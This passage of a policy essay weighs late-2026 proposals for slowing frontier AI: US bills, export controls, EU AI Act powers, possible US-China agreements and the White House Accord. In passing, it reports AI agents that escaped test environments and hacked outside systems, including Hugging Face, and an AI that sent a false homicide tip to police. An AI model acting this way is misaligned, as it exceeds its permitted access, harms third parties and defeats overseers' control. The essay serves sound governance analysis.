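Until June 2026, Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. That month, Amodei called for stricter, binding rules modelled on aviation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1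 billion a year on AI research.

Amodei's November essay would extend the government's power to training and internal use. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the five principles he proposed for a law:

1. Developers assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they report serious incidents.
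2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. Regulators can block the release, training or internal use of any that pose an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A developer that has trained a much more capable model waits 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next one, except for safety work. An agency can lengthen the wait.
5. Developers may not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match. An agency sets those levels.

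Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait is his most concrete proposal, but it is at most a third as long as the AI Futures Project's nine months. The fifth principle would limit the pace most directly, and Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power. But he does not give values for the thresholds or say how much safer a model would have to be, so it is impossible to tell how much the principle would slow anyone.

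He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Diario TI reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, accused Anthropic of lobbying for minimal oversight despite what its essays say. It also mentions a draft Anthropic bill that became public in October and would have overridden state laws. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports the first three principles but doubts they would require much of companies. Large developers already test their models, and he thinks a company could write a risk report that met only the letter of the law. He says Anthropic itself wrote a safety framework for California's law that is separate from the policy it actually follows.

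### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed at least five measures that would let the government stop or slow frontier AI development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | Who would test or check | Power to stop or slow development |
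|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block releases, halt work in an emergency, limit the growth of capabilities |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval a model needs before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies report incidents to Homeland Security | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |
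| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Pause advanced development until safety rules exist, ban superintelligence |

Only the SAFE AI Act would regulate the pace itself. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also demand a level of human oversight that would in effect ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors are two Democrats and a Republican. One of them, Rep. Sara Jacobs, said in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that "no industry gets to police itself".

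The FRONTIER Act is better suited to stopping a single dangerous model. The July version would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding of imminent risk. A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $10 million a day for each violation. Over 90 days, the maximum fine for one violation would be $900 million, less than 0.1% of the value of a trillion-dollar company. The bill would also make wilful violations a crime, which executives would probably fear more than the fine.

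Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

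The strictest proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar. It would bar anyone from training or modifying a model above 10^25 operations until a new department was fully staffed and had written its rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Because there would be no end date, a president who opposed the law could prolong the pause by failing to staff the department. One who wanted the pause over could staff the department quickly and write weak rules.

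### What the US government can already do

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already, with little preparation, make American companies slow down. It mentions the Defense Production Act as one possible legal basis but does not analyse it. The 1950 law lets the president give priority to defence contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president might use it to direct chips away from training. But the law is usually used to increase production, so companies could challenge its use to slow an industry down.

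The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate certain transactions after declaring an emergency. The threat must come at least substantially from abroad, and the transaction must involve a foreign interest. The act could therefore apply to foreign investment in a developer, or to foreign customers who rent American data centres. It is much harder to apply to an American company that trains a model in the United States for its own use.

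Export controls also concern foreigners, but the government has already used them against a frontier developer. In early June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The order ruled out mandatory licences for new models. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1. The Hungarian news site Mandiner, in *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), identifies the models as Mythos and Fable and says the department acted because of their hacking abilities. It also reports that Lieu considered an export law an awkward tool for this.

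The episode shows that the US government can act quickly. It kept two frontier models off the market for 19 days without any new law, and it also persuaded OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare concluded that the US now had a licensing system in practice.

But export law regulates who may receive a technology, so it is better suited to stopping a release than to stopping internal work like the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The June order also applied to only one company, so for 19 days Anthropic bore the cost while its rivals went on selling, which is the problem a general law is supposed to solve.

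Karpf mentions another existing power, which is to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has argued that the commission could use it much more aggressively. That would make carelessness more expensive, but companies would pay only after someone had been hurt.

### The European Union's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and restrict their sale in Europe. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine for a company with $5 billion in annual revenue would be $150 million. A company could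 owe the same amount under the FRONTIER Act after defying an emergency order for 15 days.

These powers are more predictable than the June order because they rest on published duties that apply to every provider. But the Commission exerts pressure mainly by controlling access to the European market, so a developer could keep a model out of Europe and go on training its successor in California.

The Commission may soon learn how far its powers reach. Reuters reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, over agents that escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Act has much the same weakness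 as American export controls, because it regulates products while much of the danger arises inside companies.

### Slow laws and inexperienced officials

The record supports the objection that law is too slow. European legislators rushed to add rules for generative AI in 2023, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2026. In the US, a House committee approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in early January will lapse.

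Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They could pass a bill in the House, and probably in the Senate with a few Republican votes. If every member voted, they would be 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate of overriding a veto by President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes Trump as hostile to anything that could hinder the industry.

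Even a law passed quickly might take effect too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so a bill signed in January 2027 would not fully apply until July 2028. Members of the AI Futures Project have median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates coding, and they all want strong limits in place by that point.

The objection that governments act too slowly is weaker for emergency powers. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary order halts almost immediately, and the June withdrawal suggests that officials can use such powers within days. Congress can also authorize an agency to set limits and adjust them as models improve, without voting on each one. The AI Futures Project recommends that companies and the government test the rules on a small scale in the meantime, starting with 5% to 20% of computing power for published safety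 research. Amodei similarly argued in September that companies should set standards together while legislators work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

A lack of expertise is harder to fix with a statute. Amodei acknowledges in his June essay that regulators often lack the information to decide complicated trade-offs well, and that a technology's effects may be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Karpf adds that the companies can pay more than anyone who tries to check on them. He often sees Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so he expects underpaid evaluators to end up working for the companies they assess.

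The government has some expertise to build on. A draft bill from June would have given CAISI permanent legal authority and funding as the government's technical authority on frontier AI, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Another bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their own successors, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. How much expertise officials need also depends on the rule, since checking where a company's chips are working takes far less than judging whether its risk of catastrophe is 1% or 3%.

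### Political punishment and favouritism

A government that can stop a company's work can use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic has reason to worry, because it clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 after questioning how the military was using its AI. In July, the Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) described the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as still angry about the clash. Nothing suggests that the June withdrawal was retaliation, and the models' hacking abilities were a serious concern, but outsiders cannot easily rule retaliation out because the government doesn't publish its criteria. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information.

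Legislators can make such abuse harder. The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires a written finding before a final order, gives the company an expedited hearing at which the commerce secretary must justify the order, and allows an appeal to the courts. It also bars other federal officials from restricting a model on the same grounds by other means, such as export law. Amodei would confine the power to block models to his four areas of risk and add safeguards against political favouritism. By contrast, Rep. Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's approval to operate and to renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). That would regularly give politicians a chance to bargain with each company over its survival.

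A government may also be too friendly to the industry to use its powers. Trump regards AI as an engine of the stock market, AP reports, and has encouraged companies to police themselves. Courts can overturn an order that unfairly singles out a company, but they can rarely force a president to issue one. Under a reluctant administration, a law would have a better chance of slowing development if it set the limit itself, such as a 90-day wait or a fixed share of computing power, and let state attorneys general enforce it.

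## The case for agreement between governments

A national law applies only within that country, so if only the US slowed down, Chinese companies could eventually take the lead. Some people therefore want the countries that host frontier developers to slow down together. Each government would accept the same limits, impose them on its own companies and let the others check that it has done so. In practice this mainly means the US and China, because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese.

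Under such an agreement, each government would still need national regulation to make its own companies comply. Unlike national law, the agreement would have no court or police force to enforce it, so if either the US or China broke it, the other would have to impose the penalty itself, for example by resuming development.

The main argument for an international agreement is that it could gain more time than a slowdown in one country. The AI Futures Project thinks a national slowdown can gain a year or so at most, while an agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a member of the group, estimates that the 60- to 90-day wait Amodei wants for new models would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by only about 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland believes that making the risk very small requires many years of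 slowdown, while Amodei hopes to achieve a great deal with an extra year or two. A national slowdown might almost be enough if Amodei is right, but it would fall far short if Lifland is right.

### What the July letter asked for

The companies' own staff made the most prominent request for an international effort. The 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wrote that competition discourages every company and every country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the text asks only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a stop or a pause.

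People with very different views signed this modest request. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned response would be better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped the governance would not become excessive.

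The signatures, which later passed 1,300, therefore show that many people inside the companies want the option of a slowdown, but not that they want one now. Fist and Khan take a similar position in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They want the US to prepare now with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

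### Amodei's ladder of agreements

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Amodei's September essay sets out four possible levels of agreement with China. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, the third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the highest is a full pause.

A ban on such weapons has the best chance because an engineered virus could kill people in both countries. Amodei said in September that he hoped Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, would agree on one. *Silly* (2026), a post on A Plebe's Site, objects that nobody could detect a violation before someone used the weapon. A narrower deal would avoid much of this problem. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* proposes that both countries require makers of custom DNA and RNA to check orders against databases of dangerous pathogens.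 Inspectors could test whether a supplier does this, whereas they can't easily see what a researcher asks an AI model. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, so if only the United States required screening, customers could order from China instead. The burden would fall mainly on DNA and RNA suppliers, which makes the deal easier to accept but also means it would not slow AI.

Shared testing of models before release would require more of each country, because it would have to reveal something about its best systems. The two governments could agree on a set of dangerous capabilities, run the same tests at home and share the results but not the models. But tests before release would not cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

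A speed limit is the first level that would directly slow development. Amodei cites as a precedent SALT, the talks in which the US and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their long-range nuclear missiles. Aditya Sinha replies in the New Indian Express that satellites can count missiles, but that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Amodei himself expects a speed limit to be "very difficult" to negotiate because both countries have military reasons to continue.

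A full pause would require even more trust or closer inspection. In November Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he apparently thinks the speed limit is the most one could realistically hope for.

### Plan A and a draft treaty

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a more ambitious agreement, in which the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group published the scenario on July 9, 2026, and Axios reported on it the same day in *First look* (2026).

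In the scenario, the US government concludes after several alarming AI models that it cannot control events while the race continues. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that US analysts warn China would carry on if the US slowed alone, so the US seeks a joint system of regulation. The two countries reach a deal in 2029. They hold AI to about the level of top human experts between 2030 and 2035, then pause until 2040 while researchers improve alignment. Life would still change very quickly. Only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group.

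Plan A would make AI research public, so violations would be easier to spot and companies would gain less from capability research, because their rivals could read the results. It would also let other companies and countries catch up. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, describes this as a way to prevent a few executives, officials or states from monopolising superintelligence. The US would give up a lot by publishing the algorithms behind its lead. The AI Futures Project concedes that the US has much less reason to publish everything outside an international deal, although this depends on how much China would steal anyway.

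The deal would also have to hold through a long slowdown, while both countries accumulated chips that they were not using to improve AI. If it collapsed, either country could use all its chips for training at once, and AI might advance faster than if there had been no agreement. The group therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to both sides' computing power that would discourage either from breaking the deal. The threat would replace the fines a national regulator could impose, but carrying it out would be far more dangerous.

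Preparation would make such a deal much less disruptive. The group suggests modifying data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. Without these modifications, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. This is a strong reason to develop the tools the July letter asked for in advance.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk of extinction from AI, take a stricter approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes the full text of an example treaty. The treaty would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence until it was safe to continue, with no fixed end date. The researchers acknowledge that the US would give up its technological lead, that inspections might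 leak sensitive information and that industry and financial markets would suffer.

The two plans differ most over research. One critic, in the forum post *AI 2040 Plan A*, thinks Plan A falls short because it does nothing to stop research that could produce dangerous discoveries. The draft treaty addresses this, but governments would then have to police ideas, which people can develop without a large data centre. Lifland would accept either plan. He wants the US to pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, the US would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

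### Where the two governments stand

Neither government has shown any sign of accepting such a plan. The day after Amodei published his essay, Trump said the US was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

The playbook remark came from the Global Times, a Chinese state-backed tabloid, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation has some basis, since Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The Global Times also claimed that he wanted to exclude China from global AI governance, which is harder to reconcile with his proposal to negotiate with China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry was less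 specific and urged others to drop "fear-mongering and confrontation", according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*.

Trump and Xi discussed AI during Xi's state visit to Washington later that month. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that on September 25 the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, and that the Chinese government confirmed both the next day. The two governments scheduled the next exchange for November. The American statement calls all AI "super intelligence" because Trump dislikes the usual name, so its "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about AI that surpasses humans.

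The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, Washington could explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But the hotline doesn't limit what either country builds. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had urged both sides to use the talks to discuss the loss of human control over AI and begin considering how to moderate the speed of development.

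Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said that AI development must always remain under human control. Xi's statement leaves more room for a future agreement than Trump's, though it commits China to nothing specific. A few days earlier, other world leaders had called for controls on AI, and neither country had joined them, according to UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026).

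The two governments have reached one understanding that is more specific. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*. Like a ban on biological weapons, the understanding ruled out a use that neither side wanted without limiting the pace of development.

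### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

Opponents of a slowdown argue that only the US would comply. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* compares the idea to the Paris climate agreement, under which the US promised early emissions cuts while China could let its emissions rise until about 2030. Dossier expects an AI deal to be worse, since satellites cannot show how far a Chinese model has progressed. This is a serious objection to an agreement without inspections, but neither Plan A nor the draft treaty relies on trust. The US has also left the Paris agreement twice, so Chinese negotiators could reasonably doubt that an American promise would outlast one president.

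People also reject a purely national slowdown out of fear of China. The AI Futures Project replies that such a slowdown would hold back Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to distill and fewer American discoveries to copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly observes that most advances in one country soon spread to the other or are stolen. The AI Futures Project expects that, because of this dependence, China would need about a year to close a lead of only four to eight months if American development stopped.

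A simple calculation shows how much the delay from an American slowdown depends on whether China learns from American progress. If American companies are six months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese companies keep up their old pace, China catches up after a year and the delay is only six months. But if China would need a full year to cover those six months of progress without learning from the US, about half its present speed depends on American progress. Halving American speed might then cut China's by a quarter, so China would need two years to catch up and the delay would be a full year.

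The reply therefore doubles the time a national slowdown can gain, but only to about a year. That may be enough for Amodei, though not for Lifland. Security could matter as much as speed, because a country that can steal the newest American model does not need to develop AI faster than the US. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while improving security could even leave the US with a larger lead once AI surpassed human abilities.

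Sinha describes a model of the race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that suggests what might persuade China to agree to a slowdown. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it, as opponents of a slowdown fear. According to Sinha, the model shows that convincing the country behind that a catastrophe would be worse than it thought prevents this outcome, while reducing its supply of chips does not. If so, sharing evidence about incidents like the Hugging Face attack could do more for an agreement than export controls, and the hotline might be useful for sharing it. Describing the race as winner-takes-all works against an agreement because it makes winning look more valuable.

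Goldstein and Salib (2026) rely more on pressure in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They think China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the US should offer a mutual slowdown and be prepared to threaten throttling if China refuses. Their proposal is compatible with Amodei's wish to keep export controls during negotiations, but not with a permanent American lead, because the US would eventually have to give up some of its advantage in return for China's restraint, as it does in Plan A.

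### Who would control the agreement?

Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate power. To prevent secret training, the parties would have to monitor large stocks of chips around the world, including in countries that had no say in the terms. Whoever ran that system could use it to favour allies or keep competitors weak. Sinha raises a similar concern about India, which he places third in the AI race, because every measure that slows China would also slow India.

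The paper proposing the draft treaty accepts that the agreement could give authoritarians new opportunities, but considers the present course more dangerous. Plan A tries to reduce this problem by publishing research and letting other countries catch up, but each country that catches up is another that could break the agreement. A deal between the US and China alone would be easier to negotiate and police, but it would let two governments decide how fast everyone else may develop AI.

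## The case for companies writing the rules with government backing

Some people want to combine the companies' knowledge with the government's power, because no treaty is in sight and a hostile president can veto a federal law. Companies know how their models work and can change a rule within weeks. A government can get reluctant companies to negotiate, protect them legally when they cooperate and threaten to impose its own rules if theirs fail. It can also give the rules a democratic legitimacy that an agreement among chief executives lacks. To slow development, the companies would draft terms, such as the same waiting period before they use a new model in research. Officials would approve the terms, and a company that broke them would expect harsher treatment from the government.

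*Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026) quotes Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, on why regulators need the companies' help. He thinks governments are so far behind that they often do not know what to ask, and that rules written without the industry's knowledge might fail or do harm. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. But Hatheway concludes that a review body designed with the companies under review would not be independent. Officials who need the companies' advice because they lack expertise will also find it hard to notice when that advice is self-serving.

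### Why self-regulation may need a credible threat

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the classic account, describes enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion, which is cheap and often enough. If a company keeps breaking the rules, the regulator moves up to warnings, fines, criminal charges and finally the loss of the company's licence. The regulator rarely has to go that far, but persuasion works better when the company knows it could. Governments can treat a whole industry the same way, letting it regulate itself first and moving to stricter regulation if that fails.

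Political scientists call a related effect the shadow of hierarchy. Fritz Scharpf used the phrase for negotiations in which the participants know that the state can impose an outcome if they don't agree. An industry in that position may accept a costly rule of its own if it thinks the government is otherwise likely to pass a worse law.

The illustrative prisoner's dilemma described earlier gives a rough idea of how likely government action must be to deter a developer from rushing. The developer gets 0.36 if both sides slow down and 0.50 if it rushes alone. If the government could take away the full 0.50, the developer would still rush unless it saw more than a 28% chance of that happening, because a 72% chance of keeping 0.50 is worth 0.36. If the penalty took only half of the 0.50, the chance would have to be above 56%.

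Ayres and Braithwaite also describe a middle course called enforced self-regulation. Each company writes its own rules, a regulator approves them or sends them back, and breaking an approved rule is illegal. A regulator could use this method to make Anthropic's 14-day wait binding, or reject it as too short. But each company would have reason to propose the weakest rule it thought the regulator would accept, so a slowdown would also need a minimum standard for all companies.

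A regulator that deals with the same few companies for years may grow too close to them. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite would give public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the right to go to court.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and six companies signed the nearest American equivalent on September 29, 2026. The signatories, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's AI company and Nvidia. The text fills a single page and asks companies that train or deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls:

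1. **Internal controls** monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An independent auditor or evaluator** from outside the company checks the controls again.
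4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards". According to the text quoted in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), turning the measures into law might make sense "over time". The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

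The Accord does not limit the pace of development. The companies did not agree to cap their computing power, wait between models or stop training when a model fails a test. Business Standard describes the aim as stronger safeguards without slower development. A company might slow down to fix a problem its monitoring found, but that would be its own decision. The Accord also lets each company choose its auditor and sets no common testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits.

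The Accord showed that a government can bring more companies into an agreement. Meta and Musk's company both signed, although neither is a founder of the planned standards body. Zuckerberg, who had opposed industry-wide coordination, called the Accord a starting point for common standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The two companies may have signed readily because the Accord required so little of them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

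Internal teams can help only if executives listen to them. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported while the companies were at the White House that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Boards have limits too. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, and Lawfare cited the turmoil as evidence of self-regulation's shortcomings.

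### What the government and the companies have done since

On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that includes the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

The force soon took a firmer position than the Accord. Anthropic had disclosed that its AI sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and interacted improperly with government websites. The force replied that reporting security incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional" for companies, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*. This resembles the threat that the theory requires, but it concerns incidents, not the speed of development.

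Officials and the six companies set the first deadlines on December 3, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. By December 31 the companies are to form internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will introduce their internal controls. By January 31 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have board committees review compliance. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). None of the deadlines concerns the pace of development, and the first is still weeks away, so it is too early to judge compliance.

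The auditors' independence is already in dispute. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. The article is hostile to Amodei, but an evaluator that earns an average of $200 million a year from one client has a reason to keep that client happy.

The administration's threat to regulate is also weak. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Since Trump could veto a federal law, state regulation is the more believable threat for the next two years. Illinois already requires safety audits, and California passed laws in October setting up a process to validate AI auditors.

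### How well companies kept earlier promises

The Accord follows two earlier sets of voluntary commitments. The Biden administration obtained the first from 15 companies in July and September 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. In the second, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
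|---|---|---|---|
| **Main promises** | Test models before release, protect them from theft, share information about risks | Publish a safety framework that defines intolerable risks | Set up four layers of controls and audits |
| **When a company must stop development** | Never | When it cannot keep risks below its own limits | Never |
| **Penalty for a breach** | None | None | None |

Only the Seoul commitments included anything like a pause. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below the limits in its framework. But each company set its own limits and judged for itself whether it had reached them.

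*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct under the 2023 promises. The average was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI came first with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17% there, and 11 of them scored zero. Some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, so the scores measure proof of compliance more than compliance itself. Companies deciding whether to slow down would face the same problem, because each would need proof that its rivals were slowing down too.

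The Seoul promise to publish a framework was easier to check. The Frontier Model Forum counted 12 major developers that had published one, so at least four of the original 16 signatories had not. Written limits can still matter, as OpenAI's slower work on Astra in August 2026 suggests. But OpenAI already had a framework before Seoul, so the summit deserves little credit for that.

### Talks under government supervision

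A government could also supervise talks between the companies without approving their rules. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but they still want structured safety talks as a stopgap until "real leadership" arrives in Washington.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes several ways to arrange such talks. Officials could lead them, agencies could publish guidance on what companies may discuss, or companies could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Stanley Woodward, the head of the department's antitrust division, has offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. He has also mentioned a 2014 cybersecurity policy as a possible model. Under it, companies can share technical details about threats, such as signs of an attack and defences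 against it, but keep prices, output and strategic plans private.

Under similar rules, OpenAI could have told its rivals how its agents reached the internet in July without revealing when its next model would be ready. Such warnings would make accidents less likely but would not slow development. In a coordinated slowdown, companies would have to decide together on the pace of development and the timing of releases. The Mondaq article cautions that the 2014 policy may not cover coordination on either, and advises companies to keep making their decisions independently.

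An official acting as mediator could solve part of this problem. The official could ask each company privately what it would need from its rivals before it slowed down, then propose one set of terms for all of them to accept or reject. The companies would not have to show one another their plans, and the mediator could tell if each was only waiting for the others, as in a stag hunt. The terms might still need legal approval, and a mediator with no power to punish could not enforce them on a company that preferred to race.

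Who else takes part also matters. Trump has considered a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but has not named members or explained how it would work. The American National Standards Institute's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) offers a more open model, inviting industry, government, academics and civil society to write a framework for frontier AI together. This is closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, although a large group that works by consensus may struggle to keep up with advances in the models.

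### A first draft of the law or a substitute for it

Critics fear that voluntary rules give politicians an excuse not to pass binding ones, and the reactions to the Accord support that fear. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as if the job were done, according to Basu. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, accepts that officials need information from AI companies, but he told Semafor that the companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author".

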